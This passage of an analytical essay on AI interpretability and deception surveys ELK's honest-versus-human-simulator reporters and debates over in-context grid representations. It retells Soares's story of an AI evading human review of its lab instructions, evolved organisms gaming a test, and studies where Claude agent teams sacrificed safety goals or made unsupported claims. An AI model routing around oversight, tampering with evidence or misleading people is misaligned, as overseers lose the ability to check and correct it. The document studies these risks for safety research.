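Mayer replied that a system with such entries would already be a lot of progress, since people don't understand even the internal structures of current neural networks. He added that a world model's size would make it hard to interpret even with readable labels. He also said that every way of building an intelligence runs into this problem, so it doesn't count against his project specifically. Byrnes answered that if every approach has the problem, that is a reason to solve it before building AGI by any of them.

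As a middle option, developers could label a few variables by hand, or connect them to known sensors, and let the system learn the rest. The garden assistants are an example, since we know what the rain gauge measures. The question is then how well we can work out the meaning of all the other variables from the few we know.

### Arithmetic on a clock

Mayer also objected that Wentworth's post implied a false conclusion, though he thought every statement in it was true. His counterexample is modular arithmetic, which we use on a clock when we work out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In the programming language Python, this is one short expression, (9 + 5) % 12, which adds the numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 12. A neural network can solve the same problem with Fourier transforms, which express numbers in terms of waves.

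A simplified version goes as follows:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour. Nine becomes 270° and five becomes 150°.
2. Look up the sine and cosine of each angle.
3. Combine them by the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching rule for sines. This gives a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which belong to an angle of 60°.
4. Give every possible answer c from 0 to 11 the score cos(60° − 30° × c), and choose the highest. The winner is c = 2, with a score of 1.

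Mayer says that a Python translation of this procedure would be harder to understand than the one-line version. We know what every quantity in the four steps stands for, so the difficulty doesn't come from missing labels. The example shows that interpretability depends on how a system computes something, as well as on connecting its symbols to the world.

Byrnes replied that the example is unrepresentative because the Python version has no unlabelled parameters, whereas any AGI would need some to do a real-world task. He proposed comparing an image classifier with 100 million weights to one with five million lines of Python and a million nonsense variable names. He said the Python program is less inscrutable, but not hugely so.

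Mayer answered that people could transform the Python code to make it easier to read without changing its results. He also vaguely recalled image classifiers that were worse than neural networks but much easier to interpret, and guessed that they were at most a few hundred lines long. Byrnes was sure that a few hundred lines was too few, since people recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object, and any program that does the same has to store what they look like. A clever rewrite can remove needless complexity, as it does in the clock example, but the complexity of the visual world will remain. Byrnes's argument is the stronger one for AGI, although Mayer's example is still a valid counterexample to the claim he was answering.

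### Two reporters for one Bayes net

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine what happens when we know the format and try to train a system to tell us the contents. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they wrote the report, describes the core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report* as learning how to map an AI's model of the world to a human's.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But some actions make the video look good by tampering with the camera, so the diamond may be gone even though the video shows it in place. To predict the faked picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, and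 in that sense it "knows" the picture is faked. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

They then assume that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, and that people also have a Bayes net in their heads. They don't believe real systems are this tidy, but they reason that a reliable training method should work in the tidy case too.

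Two different reporters could come out of the training:

- The *direct translator* looks up the relevant variables in the predictor's net and converts them into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

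People write the training answers, and can do so reliably only when they can tell what happened. So the training set contains situations like the first three below, but not the fourth.

| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers clumsily with the camera and takes it | No | No | No |
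| A thief tampers undetectably and takes it | No | Yes | None in training |

To see why training can't be relied on to pick the translator, write x for the actions and the first part of the video, v for the predicted second part, and z for everything the predictor has inferred. The translator's answer to a question q is some function T(q, z). The simulator's answer is H(q, x, v), where H stands for human judgement. The label is H(q, x, v) as well, because a person who watched the video wrote it. Training minimises

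Σ loss(answer, H(q, x, v)),

where the sum runs over the training examples. The simulator makes this as small as it can be by definition. The translator does equally well if people are right in every example, because T(q, z) then equals H(q, x, v) throughout. The loss is the same for both, and adding a million more examples of the same kind would not change that.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 examples, the translator incurs 50 penalties for giving the true answer, while the simulator incurs none.

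### Better data and extra penalties

Christiano and colleagues look for ways to break the tie between the translator and the simulator, using a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other looks for a case where it fails. One method is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks only three others and sees nothing wrong. A simulator of that observer will give wrong answers in training. But a simulator that checks all hundred flaws will do as well as the translator in training, and it will still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

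"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers giving people AI assistants to extend their understanding. The objection is that training a network may take much less compute than any process that acquires the same knowledge and also explains it to people, so the predictor could still know more than they do for the same amount of compute. If people instead adopted whichever Bayes net predicts best, that net might have no variable for the diamond, and they would again have to work out what unlabelled nodes mean.

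Developers could also penalise complexity, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, whereas the translator is more like a dictionary. This works if the predictor's net is fairly small. As the net grows, the dictionary grows with it and at some point becomes longer than the model of human thinking.

A subtler penalty uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predicted video comes last, so developers could treat a reporter that depends on it as suspect and favour reporters that read earlier variables. Christiano and colleagues respond with a counterexample in which a thief rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. The penalty can therefore favour a reporter that predicts what people will believe, because it can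 answer from earlier variables than one that reports whether the diamond is safe.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The simulator can also earn this reward, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

These worst-case arguments show that each method could produce the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They also leave some hope for penalties on computation time, since the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. Knowledge of structure helps somewhat here, because nobody could penalise a reporter for reading late variables without knowing which variables come late.

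Still, the example supports Byrnes more strongly than the garden does. The predictor has the same known format in both cases, yet one reporter is honest about the diamond and the other tells people what they would have believed anyway. Even the honest reporter would leave a good deal unknown, because Christiano and colleagues ask it only about the outside world, such as whether the diamond is gone, and not about what the system is trying to do.

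### Graphs or induction heads

Byrnes said that the format of a world model reveals little about manipulation, and gave connections on graphs and induction heads as examples of formats. Researchers have since argued over nearly the same pair.

This line of work began when Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed sixteen unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They wandered from word to neighbouring word, listed the words they passed, and gave the list to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to continue the list with a word next to the last one on the grid, but the prompt did not mention the grid.

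As the list grew longer, the model got better at this, and something happened to its activations. Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most, a method called principal component analysis (PCA). The plot looked like the grid. When they used a ring of words instead, it looked like a ring. They measured the fit with the *Dirichlet energy*,

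E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low energy means that neighbouring words have similar activations. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, which suggested to them that the model first learns the structure and then uses it.

They also considered whether the model simply copies earlier steps. A perfect copier gives a valid answer whenever the current word has appeared before. By their formula, the chance of this after l words on a graph of n nodes is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ, which is 99.8% for sixteen nodes after 100 words. The model improves far more slowly, so they concluded that copying couldn't explain its performance. But this rules out only a perfect copier, and a step might have to appear many times before an induction head copies it with confidence.

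Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, took up the case for copying. Consecutive words in the list are always neighbours, so an induction head that repeats what followed the current word earlier will give a valid answer. Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads by how much they behaved like induction heads, and separately by how much they behaved like the previous-token heads that induction heads depend on. Switching heads off had these effects on accuracy, the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours:

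| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

The grid stayed in the plot when the induction heads were removed, but disappeared when the previous-token heads were. Arditi's explanation is that a previous-token head mixes some of the preceding word into the current one, and the preceding word is always a neighbour. To test this, Arditi gave each of the sixteen words a random vector and added to it the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this single step, PCA showed a clear grid. On this account, the grid in the activations is a by-product of copying. Arditi admits that real heads transform what they copy, and that the account doesn't explain why the grid appears so late in the list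 when previous-token heads are active from the start.

Ransome (2026) tested whether the model uses the grid in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*. Removing the three directions in the activations that carried most of the grid cut accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions made no difference. Switching off the top 32 "copy heads" (apparently Arditi's previous-token heads) cut accuracy to 28%, and doing both cut it to 20%, barely above the 18.8% expected from guessing. So the grid seems to contribute to the model's accuracy rather than being only a by-product.

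### Two graphs at once

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave the same model a choice between the four-by-four grid, which has 24 connections, and a ring of sixteen words, which has 16. They mixed walks on the two graphs in segments of 100 words and varied the share from the ring.

They first fitted a curve to the model's accuracy, on the assumption that it starts out sceptical of each graph and becomes convinced as evidence builds up. The starting point for graph k was

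bₖ = b₀ − λ C(Gₖ),

where C is the number of bits needed to list the graph's connections, 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. A positive λ means that the model needs more evidence for the more complicated graph, and this is what they found. They argue that induction heads would give a λ of about zero. That seems too quick. With fewer connections, a walk of the same length repeats each one more often, so a copier that grows more confident with repetition would also settle on the ring sooner.

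Kowalyshyn and colleagues next applied PCA to the activations. When half the segments came from each graph and both graphs used the same words, the grid and the ring appeared in separate, perpendicular sets of directions. They say copying would have produced a single blend of the two, but they didn't simulate a copier to check. Their energy measure also supports them less than they suggest. In the ring experiment it rose from 0.785 with a short list to 0.828 with a long one, and they define a lower figure as a better fit.

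Their main evidence comes from intervening on the model. They made 200 pairs of lists, each with one walk on the grid and one on the ring, that ended on the same word. They recorded the activations at the last word of one list (the "clean" one) and pasted them into the model at the last word of the other (the "corrupt" one). To score the result, they took the model's average preference for neighbours in the clean graph minus its average preference for neighbours in the corrupt graph, and called this Δ. The effect of pasting is

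(Δ after pasting − Δ corrupt) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupt),

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the clean preference carries over completely. They also calculated a separate score for neighbours whose connection to the last word never appeared in the corrupt list.

| Layer (of 32) | Effect of pasting | Score for connections absent from the corrupt list |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
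| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The nearly complete effect at layer 30 is expected, because the model has little left to compute so close to the output. In the last column, the model came to favour connections that the corrupt list didn't contain, but copying could explain this. The pasted activations came from the clean list, where a walk of 1,400 words on the grid takes each connection about 29 times in each direction. An induction head could have copied the right neighbours from that list, and the pasting would then have carried them across.

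In a different intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the activations separately over 1,000 grid lists and 1,000 ring lists, took the difference, and added five times that difference to the activations for new ring lists. This moved the model 0.449 of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it 0.019, and a vector computed after shuffling the grid and ring labels moved it −0.006. These results are harder to explain away, and they suggest that the model carries some general signal about which graph it is in. Adding the difference had much less effect on individual connections that the list hadn't shown. They conclude that the model both copies and represents structure, which also fits Ransome's results.

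*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use such a layout for another task. The researchers showed open-weight models a walk on a grid of words, then gave them examples of a rule such as "go two steps down" and asked them to apply it to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on the four-by-four grid, even though the layout was present in the activations. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* in a given context if researchers can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response.

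### What the answer would tell us about honesty

Suppose the sixteen words are places in a public garden, and an assistant has learned from visitors' walks which places are next to each other. The assistant recalls steps that people have taken before if Arditi is right, or has something more like a map if Park and colleagues are right. With either kind of knowledge, it could direct a visitor to the exit by the shortest route or past a gift shop that pays it a commission, so we would not know which it will do even if the dispute were settled.

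They would know something about what it can do. An assistant with a usable map could plan a long detour that no visitor has ever taken, while one that only recalls single steps would find this much harder. This matters for safety because a system can't carry out a deception it is unable to plan. But the same ability would help an honest assistant find a way round a flooded path.

The dispute also matters to anyone who hopes to detect manipulation by reading a system's activations. Some models contained a clear representation of a grid but could make little use of it, and the same might be true of a representation of the visitor's beliefs.

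## Parts and wholes: whether understood or harmless components add up

Even if researchers settled the dispute about the word grids and correctly explained each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, they might still be unable to explain the model as a whole. Similarly, a system may be harmful even if its developer has checked that each part is harmless.

A property is *composable* if any system built from parts that have it must have it too. Being made of copper is composable, but weighing less than a kilogram isn't, since enough light parts make a heavy machine. The selling garden assistant suggests that harmlessness isn't composable either, because its parts together mislead the owner even though each seems harmless alone. Its Bayes net makes accurate predictions, its candidate replies can all be true, and its scoring rule just counts repair visits, the same rule a firm could use to decide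 how many repairers to hire.

### Transistors and trained networks

Wentworth argued in 2022 that a system built from interpretable parts isn't necessarily interpretable, and that the same goes for being a mere tool and for being aligned. His main example is the transistor, a switch that lets current through when there is a voltage at its gate. He understands transistors and knows how to wire them into a processor and a memory, how to write a compiler so that the processor can run Python, and how to write and train a neural network in Python. Although he understands every piece and how the pieces connect, he doesn't understand what is going on inside a trained network.

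Understanding a transistor means little here. We know what it does in any circuit, just as we know that a single weight in a network multiplies one number by another, but we don't know what those numbers stand for and can't find out by studying switches.

In this debate, a mere tool is something that does a job without pursuing goals in the wider world. Transistors are mere tools because they don't model their users or try to keep themselves running. But if people can build an AI agent at all, they can build it from transistors, so a system made only of mere tools can be an agent.

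It is less clear whether aligned parts make an aligned whole. Wentworth thinks there is a decent argument that a group of aligned agents will itself be aligned if its members are capable enough. They could predict which individual actions would make the whole group behave well, and they would want to take those actions. The argument fails for agents who can't see how their actions affect the whole group, and he thinks people in large organisations are usually in that position. At the extreme, making sure that no logic gate does anything suspicious while a program runs would not stop the program from being malicious.

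Safe transistors don't make an AI safe. Wentworth has the same worry about plans that rely on small pieces, such as hiring ten thousand researchers to explain one small circuit each, or splitting a hard problem into steps small enough for a person to oversee each one. Ten thousand circuits form almost 50 million pairs, and any pair might do something together that neither circuit does alone.

### Designing parts that add up

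One reader replied that supporters of splitting problems up would agree with all of this, since they believe only that people can choose to combine understandable pieces into an understandable whole. The reader's examples of people doing so were chip factories and the Linux kernel, an operating system core with tens of millions of lines of code. The reader's own worry was that an equally powerful system that nobody understands might be much easier to build. Someone else doubted that we understand even the existing examples well enough to guarantee anything about them.

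The kernel is manageable because its programmers restrict how its parts affect each other. A program that saves a file doesn't need separate code for each kind of disk, because it calls a function that behaves the same way for all of them. Most pairs of parts never interact, or interact only through a connection with known behaviour. The reply to Wentworth therefore depends on a design that specifies what each part can rely on and what it must provide, and that prevents any other influence between parts.

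Engineers can apply this approach to neural networks. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, divide a task such as driving round a track into segments, so that they can train and verify the controllers piece by piece. To see what makes the pieces add up, suppose that controller i, starting from any state in a set Aᵢ, always brings the car safely to some state in a set Bᵢ. The whole drive is safe if the car starts in A₁ and

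Bᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ₊₁

for every segment but the last, so that each controller hands over the car in a state that the next one can deal with. If the first controller sometimes leaves a bend half a metre wider than the second can handle, the proofs about both controllers are still correct, but the car may crash.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath verify systems that contain parts too complicated to analyse, such as a network that interprets camera images, by replacing those parts with simpler probabilistic or worst-case descriptions. This works well when we can state a limit on what a part does, for example that it misjudges distances by at most a metre. It's much harder to state a limit that would stop a part from contributing to manipulation.

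Aviation regulators are more cautious about reasoning from parts. In *Composing Safe Systems*, the computer scientist John Rushby notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies complete aircraft and engines but not their components, because failures often involve unexpected interactions, in which one component does something odd and others react badly. In a paper on AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby add that testing isn't enough, and that we need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that matter.

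A trained network meets few of these conditions by default, because training strengthens any connection that reduces the error, even if it makes the network harder to follow. Systems of agents that exchange messages in English are more promising, since people can read the messages. Wentworth doubts even these because he thinks language loses too much information. He points out that clients often fail to explain to a seller what they want.

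### Deep deceptiveness

*Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) applies a similar argument to the parts of a chain of thought. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had talked to researchers at large AI companies who thought they had a decent chance of simply training an AI not to deceive people. His argument against this runs roughly as follows:

1. Deceiving its operators would help an AI achieve many of the smaller goals it pursues along the way. This is a fact about the world, like the fact that a short cut saves time.
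2. A generally capable AI is good at finding useful facts and taking advantage of them.
3. It does this by combining general ways of thinking, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle. None of these is deceptive in itself, and an AI that couldn't combine them would be crippled.
4. Training against deception teaches the AI to avoid thoughts that resemble the deceptive ones that came up in training.
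5. As the AI gets better at combining its ways of thinking, it will find new routes to the benefits of deception, including some that don't resemble anything it learned to avoid.
6. Therefore, an AI that has learned not to think deceptive thoughts may still end up deceiving people.

Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory. After its training, it automatically drops any thought about avoiding human review. It notices that long instructions lead to long delays. This happens because people are checking them, but the AI can't think about that, so it treats the delays as a technical problem. When its attempts to investigate keep breaking off, a general routine for getting unstuck translates the problem into an abstract graph, a format the AI also uses for strategy games. The graph includes the operators and how carefully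 each tends to check. An ordinary search of the graph then finds a way to send the instructions that attracts less scrutiny.

The safeguard fails because it has never had to work on graphs, even though the graph has much the same content as the thoughts that the AI dropped. The developers could extend it to graphs, but Soares thinks this might make the AI worse at strategy games, and he expects that the AI would find another route anyway.

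He also warns against relying on tests of weaker systems. Training changes a network in small steps, but those steps may improve only general skills on harmless problems. Once those skills are good enough, the first deceptive combination of them can appear suddenly.

Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to fail in other ways. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why an AI with this safeguard would resort to graphs instead of something more mundane, and Soares agreed the question was fair. The story is therefore an illustration, not evidence that real systems will behave like this. But the earlier garden assistant is a simple case that we can check. When we removed the variable for the owner's beliefs, the assistant kept sending the misleading reply because it still led to more visits.

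### Two ways out

Soares thinks the problem can be solved. One solution is to build an AI whose goals would not be better served by deception, which would make the first premise false. However hard it thought about whether to deceive its operators, the right answer would always be no. The advising assistant is a simple example. Its rule gives misleading replies low scores, so a longer list of candidates won't lead it to choose a misleading one.

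The other solution is to ensure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that takes advantage of deception. According to Soares, people who propose to train deception away are hoping for this, and it requires a far better understanding of the AI's mind than they expect. Developers might have to approve the subjects it can think about, for instance, and have people review each clever new combination of ideas that sharply raises its predicted chance of success. They couldn't work out which combinations to worry about from an explanation of each way of thinking on its own.

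Byrnes objected that the AI in the story uses its intelligence to get the experiments done but not to be honest. If it also had a strong desire to be honest, it would search for subtle ways in which its plans might mislead people, and would be pleased to find and remove them. He sees no reason why one of the two desires must eventually defeat the other. Suppose an AI spends a share x of its effort on experiments and the rest on honesty, and values the result at

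log x + log(1 − x).

The best choice is x = ½, because the value drops without limit as either share approaches zero. An AI with these values has no reason to give up either aim.

Another participant replied that punishing deception would instil only reflexes, which the AI would come to see as obstacles to its real goals. Byrnes agreed that punishment might well fail in this way and said he had no good plan for producing the desire. His objection still shows that the conclusion depends on what the AI wants as well as how capable it is. It is also close to Soares's first solution, since an AI that cares enough about honesty has little to gain from deception.

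### Deception as a property of a system and its surroundings

If no part of a system has to look deceptive, where should an inspector look? *Difficulty classes for alignment properties* (2024) starts from the idea that deception belongs to the system and its environment taken together. To judge whether an action will deceive someone, we have to predict its effects in the world, and nobody can do this reliably in a complicated environment. Other properties belong to the system alone and are easier to evaluate, such as whether a network contains a particular circuit. ("Class" is an informal term here, unrelated to the precise complexity classes of computer science.)

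The post puts objectives in the easier class. A system that searches for good plans needs a goal to score them against, and it has to store this goal internally in terms of its own concepts. An inspector who could find this goal would not need to predict every consequence of every plan.

This distinction is useful, but an objective depends partly on things outside the system. An inspector could discover that the garden system is optimizing for a high value of its combined variable for dry pavement and sensor reading, and still not know what it will do when the pavement and the reading no longer match. To find out, the inspector would have to study how the variable responds to the garden.

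An earlier post by the same writer, *Thoughts on solving deep deception*, describes simulated organisms that misled their overseer without thinking. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying organisms that copied themselves and mutated. He wanted to stop them from copying themselves faster, so he measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Eventually, organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves during the test and started again afterwards. Ofria made the test harder to detect, but the organisms evolved to speed up at random, so some got through. He solved the problem by monitoring the organisms all the time and deleting any that began to copy themselves faster than their ancestors.

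These organisms had no thoughts, so nobody could have found a deceptive one in them. Selection produced their misleading behaviour by removing organisms that were fast in the test and leaving those that were fast only outside it. The writer doesn't regard this as strong evidence about realistic AI systems, which differ from the organisms in many ways.

A commenter on *Difficulty classes* objected that the most important question is whether an AI will try to deceive us, not whether it will succeed. On this view, deception arises if the AI has a goal, deceiving people is a good way to achieve it, and nothing in the AI prevents it from finding and carrying out that strategy. The commenter thought researchers could study this in simple environments, since hardly anyone doubts that the real world sometimes rewards deception.

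The writer accepted these conditions but replied that in practice the question is one of degree, and depends on how powerful the AI is, how strongly its environment rewards deception and how many complicated ways it has to affect that environment. For example, an AI that explains why a recipe for a protein is safe has more such ways than one that could hide a flaw in some code. This seems right, and it weakens the case for treating deep deceptiveness as all-or-nothing. A safeguard that an extremely capable AI would get round might still work on a weaker one with a narrow job.

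### Teams of aligned agents

It is easier to test whether aligned agents make an aligned team, because researchers can give the same task to one agent and to several. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the task into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. The programmers couldn't message each other, but they shared a workspace.

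In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. If the program treats n patients, the average cost is

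(4,000n + 500(100 − n)) / 100 = 500 + 35n.

The agents had to choose between catching 95% of the cases and staying within the budget. Catching 95% required treating at least 27 patients, for an average of $1,445, but the budget covered at most 14, which meant missing at least half the cases.

Teams generally sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

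The other programming task was to recommend 50 news articles out of 90, half of which were misinformation. The goals were to keep misinformation to 5% of the list and to attract five million views, but the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So greater capability didn't reliably help, contrary to what we might expect from Wentworth's argument about very capable agents. However, these models may fall well short of the agents he had in mind.

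Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They used a language model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was harming patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, each of these was less common in teams, even though a team had nine agents that could have done them.

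They then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explained. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Controlling for testing, noticing and fixing reduced this gap by 84%, to 3.9 points. On the news task, the gap fell by only 16%, from 12.4 points to 10.4, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the first result much better than the second. Even the 84% is not a causal estimate, because the researchers didn't decide which teams ran tests.

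They also tried changing how the teams worked. A *safety lead* was a programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change anyone's code. A *safety document* was a statement of the safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table gives the average gain in safety over an ordinary team.

| Change | Sepsis task (points) | News task (points) |
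|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent in place of the team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The gains from the group chat on the sepsis task and from the safety lead on the news task were small enough that they could be due to chance. The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy. They seem to work in different ways, since the document apparently made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program but did not make them more likely to test it. Reviewing each programmer's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

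In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and a language model scored the proposals' ethics. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower than a single agent, but they scored higher than the single agent when an independent ethics lead was added. The gaps were smaller for most of the other models.

The programmers who ignored problems outside their own part were mostly doing what they had been asked. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents who exceed their instructions can be dangerous too. An inspector who judged each programmer by its assignment might have found no fault.

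### Agents with different users

The members of those teams shared the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each worked for a different person but drew on a shared resource. They compared these teams in 77 scenarios with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody.

In some scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight, and there wasn't enough for all of them. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at least once in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen.

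Teams sometimes failed even when one of their agents had all the relevant facts. In another setting, agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and some patients gave the relevant facts over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book one of these patients in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

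When personal assistants placed group orders, one user in each group had a special request, and another user's agent often placed the order before reading the message about it. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong. With Opus 5, 45.5% of the reruns respected the request when nothing was changed, 47.4% did when only a lead agent could place the order, and 73.1% did when the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages. Having a lead agent made almost no difference here, although it helped greatly with the shared budget.

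These are mainly failures of coordination, which can waste a team's budget even if no agent is dishonest. But agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' group orders, according to a language model whose judgements the researchers didn't check against human ones. The study doesn't establish that these claims caused the poor results.

### From teams to the inside of a network

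Both studies are evidence against the idea that a group will behave well whenever each member does. They are harder to apply to the parts of a single network. Researchers can measure how honest or careful an agent is alone and compare that with how a team behaves, but those terms don't apply to an attention head that looks one position back. Such a head also has no responsibility that it could leave to another head, and no instructions that someone could edit to put it in charge of safety.

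Another difference is that the researchers assembled their teams from models that were already trained, while the heads in a network are trained together to improve the network's output. Training them together may prevent some of the failures that occurred in the teams, where nobody checked whether the parts worked together. But if training rewards answers that mislead people, it can produce a combination of parts that misleads them, even if each part would look harmless by itself.

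The induction circuit is better evidence about networks. Its two heads do something together that neither does alone, and researchers can explain how because they traced the information that the earlier head writes and the later head uses. Explanations of parts can therefore add up to an explanation of the whole when researchers also work out how the parts connect. But if Arditi is right, the heads that attend one position back may also produce the grid of words in a model's activations, which a description of one such head wouldn't suggest. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and more than 178 million groups of three. Most of these groups probably do nothing of interest, but researchers don't know in advance which ones they can ignore.

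## Advice and manipulation: what the difference consists in

Anyone searching a network for manipulation, whether in single attention heads or in groups of them, needs to know what counts as manipulation. Byrnes's argument about storage formats also relies on the difference between advice and manipulation. The selling garden assistant tells no lies and leaves the owner free to ignore it, and both it and the advising assistant try to change the owner's beliefs.

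### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people good reasons, and from coercion, which forces them to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups.

Some philosophers think that manipulation bypasses reason. A subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without thinking would be a clear case, if such adverts worked. Few everyday tactics bypass reason so completely, so Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition fits the selling assistant, since the owner doesn't know about the rain or the commission, but not a teenager who nags a parent for a phone, because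 the parent knows what is going on.

Others define manipulation too broadly, as bringing non-rational influences into someone's thinking. That would include graphic pictures of the effects of smoking and a smart suit at a job interview, which also work on feelings and impressions. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) adds that people often accept what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, and this doesn't seem to make the speaker a manipulator.

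On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state. Robert Noggle includes false beliefs, emotions that don't suit the situation, and attention to the wrong things. The selling assistant fits this account again, because it leaves the owner with an estimate of 43%, when they would estimate 19% if they knew about the rain. Nagging still doesn't fit, since the parent needn't be wrong about anything.

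The pressure account covers nagging. On this account, a manipulator makes it harder to refuse, but not so hard that no reasonable person would. For example, a doctor might make it clear that they will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The selling assistant puts no pressure on anyone, and most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation.

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure leaves open why one word covers both. Noggle's more recent answer is that both lead people into mistakes, because someone who yields to pressure acts against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation has no strict definition and that cases only resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees.

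Several of these accounts require an intention, which makes them hard to apply to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries out different notifications and keeps the ones that hold users' attention. The algorithm may settle on some that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Michael Klenk responds that a manipulator aims to be effective and doesn't care whether the influence reveals good reasons. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains this indifference in terms of function, so the account can apply to a website whose effects nobody intended. It also applies easily to the selling assistant, whose scoring rule counts only repair visits.

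### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how we could tell that an AI system manipulates people when nobody designed it to. They discuss four factors and find problems with each.

A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. In a causal diagram, this incentive appears as a path from the system's action to its reward through the person's beliefs or behaviour. Both garden assistants have such a path, even the advising one, whose score depends on what the owner believes. So an incentive isn't enough for manipulation. It isn't strictly necessary either, because a network with random weights has a tiny chance of manipulating people.

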